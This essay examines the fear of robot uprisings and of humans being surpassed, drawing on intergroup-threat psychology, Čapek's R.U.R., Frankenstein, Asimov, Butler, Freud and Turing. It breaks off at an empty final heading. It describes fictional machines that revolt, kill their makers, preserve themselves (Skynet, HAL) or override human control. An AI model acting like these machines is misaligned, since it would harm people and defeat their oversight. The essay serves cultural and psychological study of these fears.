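# Fears of Conscious Androids Rising Against Their Makers, and the Anxiety of Being Surpassed

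## What do people fear when they fear a robot army?

In the robot uprising scenario, machines become conscious, band together and overthrow the humans who built them. Writers have told versions of it since the nineteenth century, and the word "robot" comes from one of them, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* Many people take some form of the danger seriously. In a 2023 survey cited in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), 48% of US adults agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. One proposal is that people fear the danger but also mind the thought of no longer being the most capable species on Earth. This is hard to test if we treat "the fear of robots" as a single thing, because the scenario combines at least five ideas.

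- The machines look human. Appearance can unsettle people whatever goes on inside the machine, and most working robots don't have it.
- They are conscious. Nobody can check this from the outside, so an experimenter can only vary what people believe about it.
- They act as a group. This takes no inner life at all. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes different robots, for instance a wheeled rover and a humanoid, that pass tasks to one another.
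- They revolt. Harm alone doesn't amount to revolt: a machine that crushes a worker because of a faulty sensor has not rebelled. It would have to act against the people in charge of it, in pursuit of some goal that isn't theirs.
- They surpass us. Chess programs did this decades ago, with none of the other four.

Two people who tell a pollster that they fear a robot takeover may therefore be afraid of quite different things.

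### Bodies and minds

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, defines a robot as a physical system with some programmed autonomy that moves about and handles objects. It reserves "AI" for software that acts mainly in the digital world. In *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Gray, Yam and colleagues adopt both definitions and add that many robots run on AI.

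A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape but is plainly a machine, while an android is built to look like a person, with skin, hair and a face. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) used one of each. The android, Geminoid HI-2, is a replica of its engineer. The humanoid, NAO, has a head and limbs. In a pilot study, 85 Americans watched one of the two in a short video interview and rated how humanlike it was on a seven-point scale. The android averaged 5.10 and NAO 4.05, a smaller gap than the definitions might suggest.

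The terms for what goes on inside a machine are harder to define. A being is conscious, or has subjective experience, if there is something it is like to be that being, from its own point of view. Sentience is the capacity to feel, including pleasure and pain. Autonomy is the ability to set one's own goals and act without direction. Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals, whoever set them.

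A chess program has intelligence but, as far as anyone can tell, no autonomy or consciousness. It beats grandmasters but never chooses to play a different game. A robot with only autonomy might be a garden machine that picks its own task each morning by some crude internal rule, ignores all instructions and does the task badly. A machine with only consciousness would be stranger, perhaps a light sensor with a faint experience of brightness, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and no ability to act on it.

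Sentience is the awkward case. A device that hurt whenever it got hot, and could neither move nor reason, would have sentience without autonomy or intelligence. But it would have to be conscious as well, at least on the usual view, since a pain that nobody experiences is hardly a pain. So sentience comes apart from two of the other three. (The reverse separation has a partial human parallel. Pauketat and colleagues mention pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report being in pain and are indifferent to it.)

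Most people don't separate these ideas. When Pauketat and colleagues asked 100 Americans to rank the capacities that belong to sentience, the participants treated feelings as central but also included free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence. The team found a similar overlap in experiments about a fictional assistant called Corion. In one, 256 people read either that Corion had senses and moods or that it had none. Those who read that it had them rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, with 254 people, describing Corion as independent raised its perceived sentience by about 30 points.

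The fear is hard to study because an experimenter who describes a robot as "conscious" probably also suggests that it has a will of its own. If participants then feel threatened, they may be reacting to the robot's will rather than to its supposed consciousness.

As of late 2026, AI models work as agents that carry out computer tasks with little direction, and most of them have no body. Some humanoid robots do factory work. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoids running Google DeepMind's models sorted car parts with 96% success, though *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that the company gave no number of trials. Xiaomi's humanoids reached 98% at a nut-fastening station in its car plant and 90% at sorting covers and folding bins, according to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off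 Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the Chinese firm UBTECH started production in September at a plant that can build 10,000 humanoids a year. Soft, slippery fabric is still a demanding test for such machines, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). These are humanoid robots, not androids, and experts broadly agree that no sentient AI exists yet.

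### Robots as the other group

People may fear a machine because it could injure them, but they can also feel diminished by one that does them no harm. Psychologists draw on research on human groups to explain this less obvious reaction.

According to social identity theory, people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) defined social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the social categories they feel they belong to. They assumed that people strive to think well of themselves, that membership of a group carries a positive or negative value, and that people work out that value by comparing their group with particular other groups. If they are right, people will want their own group to come out ahead in these comparisons, even when the result has no material consequences.

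The best-known evidence comes from "minimal group" experiments. Experimenters sorted participants into two groups at random but told them the sorting was based on a trivial test. Each participant then divided money between pairs of other people, identified only by a code number and a group label. They couldn't give themselves any money, and the groups had no history or quarrel with each other. Participants still favoured their own group. Fairness also influenced their choices, but many accepted a smaller sum for their own group if it put that group further ahead of the other.

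Tajfel and Turner used results like these to distinguish realistic competition, over things that both groups want and only one can have, from social competition, over which group is better. A machine could defeat humans in a social competition without taking anything from them.

The theory may not apply to machines, since Tajfel and Turner built it on human groups. It also requires that people identify with their own group and see the other group as a relevant comparison. Cranes lift more than any human without hurting anyone's pride, presumably because nobody compares themselves with a crane. Similarity helps make a comparison relevant, so a machine that talks and reasons should hurt people's pride more.

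People may identify more readily with humanity as a group when they are aware of robots. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray ran six studies with 3,312 participants. They concluded that as robot workers become more salient, differences of race and religion seem to matter less and a common human identity seems to matter more. This makes it plausible that robots can serve as an outgroup for humans, but it doesn't show that people fear them.

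Intergroup threat theory deals with the fear more directly. The psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan developed it, at first under the name "integrated threat theory", to explain hostility between human groups. As Gray and colleagues summarize it, people can perceive another group as a realistic threat to their own group's safety, jobs or resources, or as a symbolic threat to its identity or values. Robot researchers more often speak of identity threat, a perceived danger to what makes a group distinct or valued.

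Suppose a warehouse buys a robot arm and dismisses a packer. The packer has lost a wage, regardless of whether the robot looks human. This is a realistic threat. Now suppose an android sits in a café for an afternoon and every customer takes it for a person. Nobody has lost any money, but a customer who learns the truth may feel uneasy because the difference between people and things, which had seemed obvious, turned out to be easy to miss. This is an identity threat, and more specifically a distinctiveness threat, which arises when another group seems too similar to one's own.

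The two threats are harder to separate in practice. Yogeeswaran and colleagues measured them with separate five-item questionnaires, one about matters such as job losses and safety, the other about whether robotics challenges human uniqueness. The two scores correlated at 0.65, so people who felt one threat strongly tended to feel the other as well. The realistic-threat questionnaire also combined jobs and physical safety into a single score. That fits the theory, but researchers can't tell from a high score whether someone is worried about being fired or about being killed.

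### One hypothesis and four rivals

Evolutionary-status anxiety is a hypothesized unease at humans losing their rank as the most capable species. It is not a clinical diagnosis. "Evolutionary" refers to humanity's place among species, and the hypothesis doesn't assume that natural selection gave people a special fear of being outranked. In the terms of social identity theory, people with this anxiety would see the rise of capable machines as a social competition that humanity is losing. The anxiety is closely related to status threat, the feeling that another's better performance lowers one's own standing.

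At least four other explanations compete with it, and each makes different predictions about which machines will frighten which people.

| Explanation | What should raise the fear | Who should feel it most |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary-status anxiety | Learning that machines outdo humans at something people prize, even if the machines are harmless | People who set great store by human superiority |
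| Fear of physical harm | Strength, speed, weapons, the lack of an off switch | People who live or work near the machines |
| Fear of losing work | Machines that can do one's own job | People in insecure jobs |
| Distrust of the owners | A disliked company or government in control | People with little trust in those institutions |
| Fear learned from fiction | Resemblance to the robots of films and novels | People who have absorbed many such stories |

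The work explanation has decent support. Gray and colleagues review research in which older people, people on lower incomes and members of racial minorities, who all have less job security, were more likely to see automation as a threat to their jobs. Top managers were more enthusiastic about the machines than frontline staff were. People also seem to object less when robots take jobs that are too dangerous for humans, such as cleaning up after a nuclear disaster. But this evidence is about robots at work, and a packer can fear losing their job to a robot arm without imagining that it is conscious or will join a revolt.

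There is much less evidence that the fear comes from distrust of the robots' owners. Discover Magazine's *Humans and Our Alarming Fear of Robots* suggests that some people who kick delivery robots may associate the machine with a company they dislike. An experiment could test this by showing people the same robot with different logos. If distrust of owners were the main cause, the logo should affect people's reactions more than anything the robot does.

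Fiction is a plausible source of the fear because, as Yogeeswaran and colleagues point out, most members of the public have never met a real robot. They suggest that films such as *Terminator* and *Blade Runner* might explain why androids with superior abilities seem threatening. But the fear could also come first. A film about humans losing to machines may frighten people because they already dislike the idea of losing. A link between watching such films and fearing robots would fit either explanation.

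Another fear is losing a sense of control, which is different from losing a job or a rank, though it could easily accompany both. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* covers research by Feng Yu, a psychologist at Wuhan University, and colleagues, who found that exposure to highly capable robots lowered people's sense of personal mastery and raised their wish for clear social rankings.

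Fear of physical harm is probably the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because more capable machines tend to be more dangerous. Someone who fears a machine cleverer than any human may feel no wounded pride and simply think the machine would win a fight. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a machine that is plainly better than people at something they value but plainly unable to hurt them. A program that wrote better poems than any living poet might do, provided that none of the participants earned a living from poetry. If participants still felt uneasy on behalf of humanity, that would support the status hypothesis, while unease that appeared only when the machine also had a body and a weapon would count against it.

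Social identity theory doesn't imply that people always resent a group that beats theirs. Tajfel and Turner cite experiments in which losing groups accepted the other side's superiority, and sometimes thought more highly of the winners, when the contest seemed fair. People might likewise admire a machine that outdoes them, or not compare themselves with it at all. Proponents of the status hypothesis could use either possibility to explain away any study that finds no anxiety. The hypothesis is worth testing only if they specify in advance which abilities people prize as human and which machines they regard as rivals.

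## Where does the story of artificial beings rising against their makers come from?

Many creations in older stories get out of hand, but few rebel. The golem of Prague, a man of clay, runs amok, and in Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" an enchanted broom won't stop fetching water. According to an essay on machines in fiction from Aberystwyth University, these creations have no will of their own, and people eventually bring them back under control. A rebel needs a mind and usually a grievance, and the creature in Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818) has both.

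### From one creature to a race of devils

Victor Frankenstein, a young scientist, assembles a man from parts of corpses, brings him to life and abandons him in disgust. The creature is hideous but also sensitive and articulate, which, according to ANU Reporter, often surprises readers who know only the lumbering monster of the 1931 film. People reject him wherever he goes. He kills Victor's young brother, then asks Victor to make him a companion and promises that the two of them will leave Europe for good.

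In *Frankenstein*, Victor agrees to make a mate for the creature but changes his mind after starting work. He first worries that the two might hate each other, or that she might prefer "the superior beauty of man" and leave. Then he fears that they would have children, even in the deserts of the New World, and that "a race of devils" might make human existence "precarious and full of terror". He tears the half-finished female apart, and the creature takes revenge by killing Victor's closest friend and his bride.

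The war between species never happens in the novel. The creature's quarrel is with Victor, who only speculates about a wider conflict. But he already imagines much of the later robot plot, in which artificial beings multiply without their maker's help and endanger everyone. He fears what psychologists call a realistic threat, because he thinks people will die. He shows little sign of minding that the creature is stronger and faster than any human, and he thinks humans are better looking. If evolutionary-status anxiety is part of the robot story, it probably didn't enter through this novel.

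### Frankenstein on a wholesale scale

Karel Čapek published his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920, and it reached the stage in January 1921. When the play was new in New York, the Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922) reported that its inventor "goes into the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale". Čapek was Czech, despite the article's title. Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) recounts that he later credited his brother Josef with the word "robot". The word comes from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs.

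The robots in *R.U.R.* are made from a chemical imitation of living matter, not metal. A factory on a remote island mixes enough for a thousand robots at a time and spins their nerves and veins in a mill. Old Rossum, the physiologist who discovered the substance, spent ten years making an artificial man that lived for three days. A younger Rossum, an engineer, then redesigned the human body and left out whatever a worker didn't need, such as the ability to feel happy or play the piano. The robots look so human that they would be called androids today. Each costs 150 dollars, including clothes, and replaces two and a half workmen.

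Helena Glory, a young campaigner, comes to the island to free the robots. She mistakes a robot typist for a girl and the factory's managers for robots. The managers, very amused, explain that robots remember everything and want nothing. Domin, the general manager, persuades her to marry him.

Ten years later, workers in America have risen against the robots and smashed them, and other people have armed the robots to suppress the workers. Governments have bought robots as soldiers. According to a newspaper in the play, robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens in one occupied territory. Humans have also stopped having children, which Dr Gall, the factory's chief physiologist, links to their no longer being needed.

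Then robots at Le Havre found an organisation and send a manifesto to robots everywhere. In it they call man a parasite and order robots to kill every human being and then go back to work. The managers hope to trade old Rossum's manuscript for their lives, since the robots need it to make more robots. But Helena burnt it that morning, horrified that no more children were being born. The robots storm the house and spare only Alquist, the company's builder, because he works with his hands.

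In the epilogue, a year later, Alquist is the last human alive. Eight million robots have died in that year, the rest will wear out within twenty years, and he can't reconstruct the formula they beg him for. The play ends with two unusual robots, Primus and a second Helena, who each offer to die in the other's place. Alquist calls them Adam and Eve and lets them go.

### When do the robots change?

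*R.U.R.* is less clear-cut than summaries of the play, which often say that the robots become conscious and then revolt. Even in the first act, a robot occasionally throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and send the robot to the stamping mill to be destroyed, while Helena thinks it is the soul. Dr Gall is also developing nerves that feel pain, for the purely industrial reason that robots keep breaking their fingers in the machinery because it doesn't hurt.

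The decisive change comes three years before the revolt, when Helena asks Gall to give the robots souls. She hopes that they couldn't hate people if they were a little more human. (When Domin finds out, he replies that nobody can hate man more than man does.) Gall secretly alters a few hundred robots, mainly by raising what he calls their irritability. One of them, Radius, flinches when Gall pricks him with a needle, sweats with fear at the thought of the stamping mill, and tells Helena that he wants to be "master over people". Gall concludes that the altered robots are no longer machines, know that they are superior and hate everything human.

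Busman, the business manager, isn't convinced. He calculates that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and says that Gall's experiment is therefore "of no consequence whatsoever". He blames the number of robots, and thinks a revolt was bound to come once they were so many and so strong.

Gall and Busman could both be right, if the altered robots led and the others followed. The synopsis printed with the 1923 English version calls the altered robots ringleaders. In that case, most of the robot army may have no more inner life than before. Robot soldiers had already killed 700,000 people, and Helena assumes they were following a commander's orders. On this reading, the massacre requires weapons, numbers and obedience, and the consciousness of a few hundred robots matters because it changes whose orders the others obey.

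In *The Phenomenology of Robots* (1999), Kinyon discusses a scene from the original Czech text, set after the massacre, in which ordinary robots tell Alquist that they used to be machines but that, from terror and pain, "we have become souls". They hear the voices of the people they killed. She also discusses Damon, a robot leader whom the translator of the 1923 version cut, giving some of his lines to Radius. Damon orders Alquist to experiment on live robots, and Alquist picks Damon, who goes to the table out of duty and dies there stammering that he wants to live.

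If Kinyon is right about these scenes, the robots as a group seem to revolt first and acquire feelings and a conscience only after they have won. The usual summary isn't wrong about the leaders, though, because Radius clearly has a will of his own before the victory.

### What Čapek said he meant

G. K. Chesterton, Bernard Shaw and a naval officer named Kenworthy debated the meaning of Čapek's *R.U.R.* before a full London theatre in June 1923, The Spectator (1923) reported. Čapek answered his critics in the *Saturday Review*, writing that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted on Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* page. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* quotes his explanation of the two Rossums. Čapek said Old Rossum stood for the scientific materialism of the nineteenth century and wanted to create an artificial man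 to prove God unnecessary. Young Rossum was the modern scientist, who wanted to manufacture and had no interest in proving anything. Čapek said the product of the human brain "has escaped the control of human hands", and he called this "the comedy of science".

Čapek was angrier twelve years later, after a Moscow studio made a film in which mechanical robots trample the world. In a newspaper column of June 1935, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, he insisted that his own robots came from chemistry and had no cogwheels. He rejected "with outright horror" the idea that machines could replace people, or that life, love or rebellion could awaken in clockwork. He said anyone who believed this either overrated mechanics or insulted life. He had meant his rebels, "striving for a soul", as a protest against the age's superstitious faith in machines, and he admitted that the machines had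 won.

Čapek, who gave the world the robot revolt, did not think that machines would revolt. His column doesn't settle what the play means, because he wrote it fifteen years later, while angry about somebody else's film, and because Domin calls the robots machines in the play when he tells Helena that "you can't kill machines." But the column does make it hard to present *R.U.R.* as an early warning about mechanical or electronic minds. Čapek was imagining something stranger, a second kind of living matter that nature had never tried.

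### Asimov's reply

Isaac Asimov, the American science fiction writer, grew tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex", and from the 1940s he wrote about robots with three rules built into their brains as safeguards. First, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Second, it must obey human orders unless they would break the first rule. Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so would break either of the first two.

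These Three Laws would make Radius impossible, since he refuses orders, kills people and puts his own wishes above both. They didn't make Asimov's robots trouble-free, and his story "Runaround" (1942) is about debugging one. Two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. Because the robot was expensive, its makers gave it an unusually strong drive to protect itself, and there is danger near the pool. At a certain distance the casual order and the strong drive cancel out, so the robot runs in circles. One of the men breaks the deadlock by risking his own life, which triggers the highest law.

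Asimov's complex can also take a subtler form, which *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) describes as the fear that disaster may come despite programmed safeguards, because machines might develop in ways nobody intended. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), discussed in the Aberystwyth University essay, dramatizes that worry. Its humanoid robots have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, which they take so literally that they are prepared to keep people happy with permanent tranquillization or lobotomy. Humans lose control of their lives without a rebellion. Hollywood later put the revolt back into Asimov's fiction. In the film *I, Robot*, as ANU Reporter summarizes it, the androids escape the control of the Laws and threaten to enslave humanity.

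The Laws forbid harm and disobedience but don't limit ability. A robot that obeyed them perfectly could still outdo people at everything, which would make it the superior but harmless machine needed to test the status hypothesis. In a 1981 essay quoted on the Aberystwyth University page, Asimov attributed the fear mostly to losing control. As human control shrinks, he wrote, the machine "becomes frightening in exact proportion". He also thought that people have a deeper fear of irreversible change, which he traced to knowing that we grow old and others take our places. That fear is closer to status anxiety but not quite the same, since a successor can replace you without being better than you.

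### The revolt on screen

Films and television series have taken the plot apart and recombined the pieces.

| Film or series | Is the machine conscious? | Does it look human? | Does it form an army? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | The computer HAL talks as if it were; an astronaut doubts that anyone can tell | No, it is a red light and a voice | No |
| *Westworld* (film, 1973) | No clear sign of it | Yes | No |
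| *Blade Runner* (1982) | Very probably | Yes | No, a few fugitives |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Skynet, the controlling system, acts to preserve itself | The assassin does; many of the other machines don't | Yes |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (2004–2009) | The human-looking Cylons seem to be | Some models do | Yes |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | The characters are trying to find out | Her face does, but her body is visibly a machine | No |
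| *Westworld* (series, 2016–2022) | The robot "hosts" become so | Yes | Eventually |

Only *Battlestar Galactica* and the *Westworld* series combine all three features, and in both only some of the machines have them all. HAL has no human body and no allies, yet it is among the best-known killer machines in cinema. Goode finds a common pattern in stories of this kind, in which a machine intelligence becomes self-aware, rebels and outgrows the purpose its makers gave it. Skynet fits this pattern well, but the 1973 *Westworld* doesn't, since its theme park robots start killing guests for no apparent reason. In the later series, the hosts turn on visitors because those visitors have abused them.

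The machines' motives also vary. HAL thinks the astronauts are endangering the mission. The replicants of *Blade Runner* want to live longer. Similarly, the robots' leader in one English version of Čapek's play complains that "Mankind gave us too little life" (quoted in Jordan). Ava in *Ex Machina* wants to escape the building. She leaves her human helper locked inside, apparently to die, but shows no interest in ruling anyone.

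*Her* (2013) comes closest to a story solely about being surpassed. A lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an AI with a voice but no body, who outgrows him and leaves to join other AIs. She does him no physical harm, and nobody revolts. Goode still finds the film unsettling because it reduces humans to bystanders. That is one critic's reaction, and the ending may be sad more because a love affair is over than because humans have lost their rank. Whether any of these films changes what people believe about real machines is a separate empirical question.

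### Why dominance and uprising go together

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
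| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us |

Control connects the two sides of each pair, most clearly in the case of dominance and uprising. An army of machines gives its owner power over other people because it is strong, tireless and willing to kill. If the owner loses control, the same qualities that made the army useful for conquest make it a threat to the owner too.

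*R.U.R.* follows this logic closely. Governments demand more and more robots for their armies, and when the revolt comes, Gall curses old Europe for teaching robots to fight. The play also links ease with obsolescence. Domin promises a world without poverty in which nobody has to work, but ten years later no children are being born, and humanity is already dying out when the robots attack.

Cave and Dihal's scheme describes what writers have imagined, but it can't show how many readers share a given fear or how strongly they feel it. It also has no category for being outranked, which is relevant to the status hypothesis. Obsolescence is the closest category, but neither redundancy nor inferiority implies the other. A retired surgeon, for example, can be redundant without being inferior.

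### Hubris, slavery or business

Critics disagree about what the revolt stands for. The oldest interpretation is that it punishes people for playing God. The subtitle of Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* compares Victor to Prometheus, whom Zeus chained to a rock for giving humans fire, as the notes to the University of Virginia's edition explain. Jordan reads both *Frankenstein* and Čapek's play as stories in which humans try to create life and are punished with bloodshed. Čapek's Old Rossum fits this reading, since he wanted to be a scientific substitute for God.

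Čapek's play R.U.R. doesn't seem to treat the creation of artificial life as the sin. Old Rossum's creatures never hurt anyone. His artificial dog turned out as a kind of stunted calf and died within days. The dangerous robots came from young Rossum, who by Čapek's account had no metaphysical ambitions. The play's one act of piety also backfires. Helena's nurse, Nana, thinks that improving on God's world is wicked and tells her to burn Rossum's papers, which are the only thing the humans could have bargained with. At the end, Alquist blesses two artificial people.

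Others see a revolt of slaves or workers. The word "robot" supports this reading, as does much of the dialogue. Domin corrects Helena when she says that a town council "engaged" some robots, because robots "are bought and sold", and he dreams of an aristocracy living off "millions of mechanical slaves". The manifesto, addressed to "Robots throughout the world", sounds like the communist call to the workers of the world. Race is also a theme. After the first news of the revolt, Domin plans new factories in every country, making robots of different colours and languages, so that each kind will hate the others and humanity will be safe.

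Bailey (2014), in *Rude mechanicals*, argues that the metaphor has outlasted its origins. People say that robots will take our jobs and will turn on us if we give them too much freedom. Both claims sound familiar if "robots" is replaced with the name of any minority. Dihal argues for the slave-revolt reading in her chapter "Enslaved Minds". A later article by Cave and Dihal, "The Whiteness of AI", complicates that reading. They found that films and stock images mostly portray intelligent machines as white, and suggested that white audiences find it hard to imagine being surpassed by machines that aren't white.

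The ordinary robots in *R.U.R.* don't seem to suffer from their work, and they don't stop doing it, which is a problem for the slave reading. A year after their victory they have mined a billion tons of coal, are running nine million spindles day and night, and have no room left for what they produce. Radius doesn't ask for freedom either. When Helena offers him authority over other robots, he says he wants to rule people.

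Kinyon explains this with the philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave, in which two people fight for recognition and the loser becomes the winner's slave. The master comes to depend on the slave's labour, while the slave gains independence by working on the world. The robots have already reached that point, since they make everything and the humans only give orders. Radius loses this advantage by killing the humans, because a dead opponent can't recognize anyone as master. Kinyon compares him to the communist leaders whom Čapek criticized in 1924 for wanting power (*moc*) and offering no help (*pomoc*). On her account, the revolt is at least partly about rank, though the robot is the one anxious about it.

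In the third interpretation, business is to blame. Chesterton assumed in the 1923 debate that the play was about industry and capitalism, and according to The Spectator he was funniest about capitalism's "headlong yet casual" rise. Blackbird (2022), an online literary journal, describes the play as partly about how the profit motive ends humanity. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the argument more generally in a 2017 essay. When Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs imagine a superintelligence that destroys everything in pursuit of one goal, he wrote, they are picturing a company like their own, which pursues growth whatever the harm and has no conscience to stop it.

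Much of *R.U.R.* illustrates Chiang's point. Universities petition the company to make fewer robots, and the shareholders refuse. Busman says that demand, not management, controls the output. During the siege he adds up the company's accounts, tries to buy off the robots with half a billion in cash, and dies when he touches the electrified fence. The robots then run the world as the company did. When Alquist asks them whom they have produced all this for, they can only answer that it was for future generations, whom they can't make. When he asks why they killed everyone, Radius tells him to read history and says that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human.

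Profit explains the number of robots and their guns well, but it doesn't explain the ringleaders. When Helena first suggests giving robots souls, Busman objects that it "would increase the cost of production". Gall does it in secret, partly as an experiment and partly because he is in love with her. A company run only for profit would never have made Radius. Domin also swears that he never worked an hour for the dividends and wanted to free mankind from drudgery, and nothing in the play suggests that he is lying. Gall's experiment and the way people treated the robots better explain their hatred.

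The managers in the first act aren't afraid of being surpassed. They boast that robots are mechanically more perfect than people and have enormous intelligence. Domin still expects man to become "Lord of creation", since the robots will do as they are told. He can accept robots outperforming people as long as people stay in charge. This is one playwright's guess about human nature, but researchers could test it by describing the same superhuman robot to two groups of people, as obedient to one group and as its own master to the other, and equally harmless to both. If Čapek guessed right, the obedient robot should bother people much less.

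## Why would it trouble people to be surpassed?

Domin can accept robots that outperform him because he expects to keep giving them orders. Samuel Butler had imagined the reverse almost sixty years earlier, with humans ranking second to machines and living fairly comfortably. In June 1863 Butler, then a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the pen name Cellarius. The artist Rekveld, in *darwin among the machines*, knows of no text earlier than this letter that describes people building their own evolutionary successors.

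Less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler's letter to The Press, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated machinery as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. In his account, people took the place of natural selection by keeping the machines that served them and letting the rest die out. He thought watches, for example, might one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines had advanced from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, while plants and animals had barely changed. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which Butler expected to do for them what intellect had done for humans. If nothing stopped machines from improving so much faster than people, they would overtake them, which Butler called "a question of time".

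Butler thought man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat us kindly, because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He thought people would probably be better off than in their "present wild state". But he ended by demanding "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun.

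Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose preface traces it back to this letter, suggests why people might go to war with such considerate masters. In its machine chapters, a traveller finds a country that destroyed most of its machinery after a professor warned that machines might become conscious. The professor argues that their having little consciousness now doesn't rule this out, since a mollusc has little too. He considers the objection that humans would live well under the machines and that it is foolish to envy one's benefactors. He doesn't dispute that they would live well, but the thought that anything could surpass his race horrifies him, just as he would lose all self-respect if he learned that his ancestors weren't human.

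That is almost purely anxiety about evolutionary status. Butler was probably making fun of it, since readers who accepted Darwin knew that the professor's ancestors weren't human. Some reviewers thought Butler was ridiculing Darwin, but he denied it, and the passage works better as a joke about the professor.

### Blows to human pride

Sigmund Freud built a general theory on this sort of pride. In a 1917 paper, translated as *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (Freud, 1920), he claimed that science had wounded humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus showed that the earth is not at the centre of the universe, a position people had taken as a sign of their own dominance. Darwin showed that humans descend from animals. Freud credited the third and most painful blow to psychoanalysis, which taught that much of the mind is unconscious and that the ego "is not master in its own house".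 He found it unsurprising that the ego refuses to believe this.

This theory was convenient for Freud because it put his own work next to that of Copernicus and Darwin and explained his critics' disagreement as hurt feelings. He offered no evidence that anyone in the sixteenth century felt humiliated. The literary historian Dennis Danielson has argued that the usual story gets the old cosmology wrong, since the centre of the medieval universe was its lowest place, so moving the earth into the heavens could look like a promotion.

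Freud also observed that children see no gulf between themselves and animals, and neither do peoples who trace their descent to an animal ancestor. He called human conceit towards animals a late development. For the status hypothesis, this would imply that people learn to care about being at the top, and that some cultures should care much less than others.

Bruce Mazlish, a historian at MIT, argued in his 1967 essay "The Fourth Discontinuity" that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each removed a supposed break between humans and the rest of nature, and that the remaining break was between humans and their machines. He thought it was closing, because the same concepts were starting to explain both brains and computers. He blamed people's distrust of technology on human pride and the refusal to accept this continuity. In 1993 he expanded the essay into a book, *The Fourth Discontinuity*. According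 to Publishers Weekly's review, he predicted that computerized robots might become a new species while people, growing more mechanical, turned into "Homo comboticus". Kirkus Reviews found the book provocative but in the end unconvincing.

Being surpassed would be a new kind of blow, because none of these four took away humans' rank as the most capable species. People can accept that they are animals and still be the cleverest animals. Mazlish's blow is a distinctiveness threat, meaning the loss of a difference between humans and machines, and a fairly stupid machine could cause that loss if it worked the way a brain does.

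### Heads in the sand

Turing (1950) gave the name "Heads in the Sand" to the objection that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He wrote that few people put it so openly, but that it affects most who think about the subject. In his view, we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer them to be *necessarily* superior because then they could not lose their "commanding position". He expected intellectuals to feel this strongly because they value thinking more than other people do.

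Turing didn't think the argument was substantial enough to need refuting, presumably because an outcome can be dreadful and still happen. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and he suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing noticed a similar feeling behind a more technical objection. Results in mathematical logic, including one of his own, show that for any given computer there are questions it must get wrong or fail to answer. Catching a machine out, he wrote, gives us "a certain feeling of superiority". He thought the feeling was genuine but not very important, because people often give wrong answers too, and catching out one machine doesn't make us superior to all of them.

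In a BBC talk in 1951, Turing said that a machine that could think might think better than we do. Even if people stayed in charge and could cut its power when needed, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". *Mocking AI Panic* (Proudfoot, 2015) applies this remark to runaway AI, but Turing was talking about machines that people can still switch off. He was therefore guessing that control wouldn't take away the humiliation, the opposite of what Čapek had Domin feel. He added that pigs or rats could humble us in the same way if they overtook us, and that we don't worry about it only because they have shown no sign of doing so.

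Turing didn't attribute all of this opposition to pride. In another talk from around that time, he said that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs.

At least one listener rejected the diagnosis. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found a single review of Turing's first talk, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly magazine. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine, "not, however, because it frightens me", but because he thought it misused the word. Turing could have dismissed this as a frightened man's denial, but he could say the same of any denial, so none could count as evidence against him. Freud's account of his critics has the same problem.

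### Dogs, gorillas and chickens

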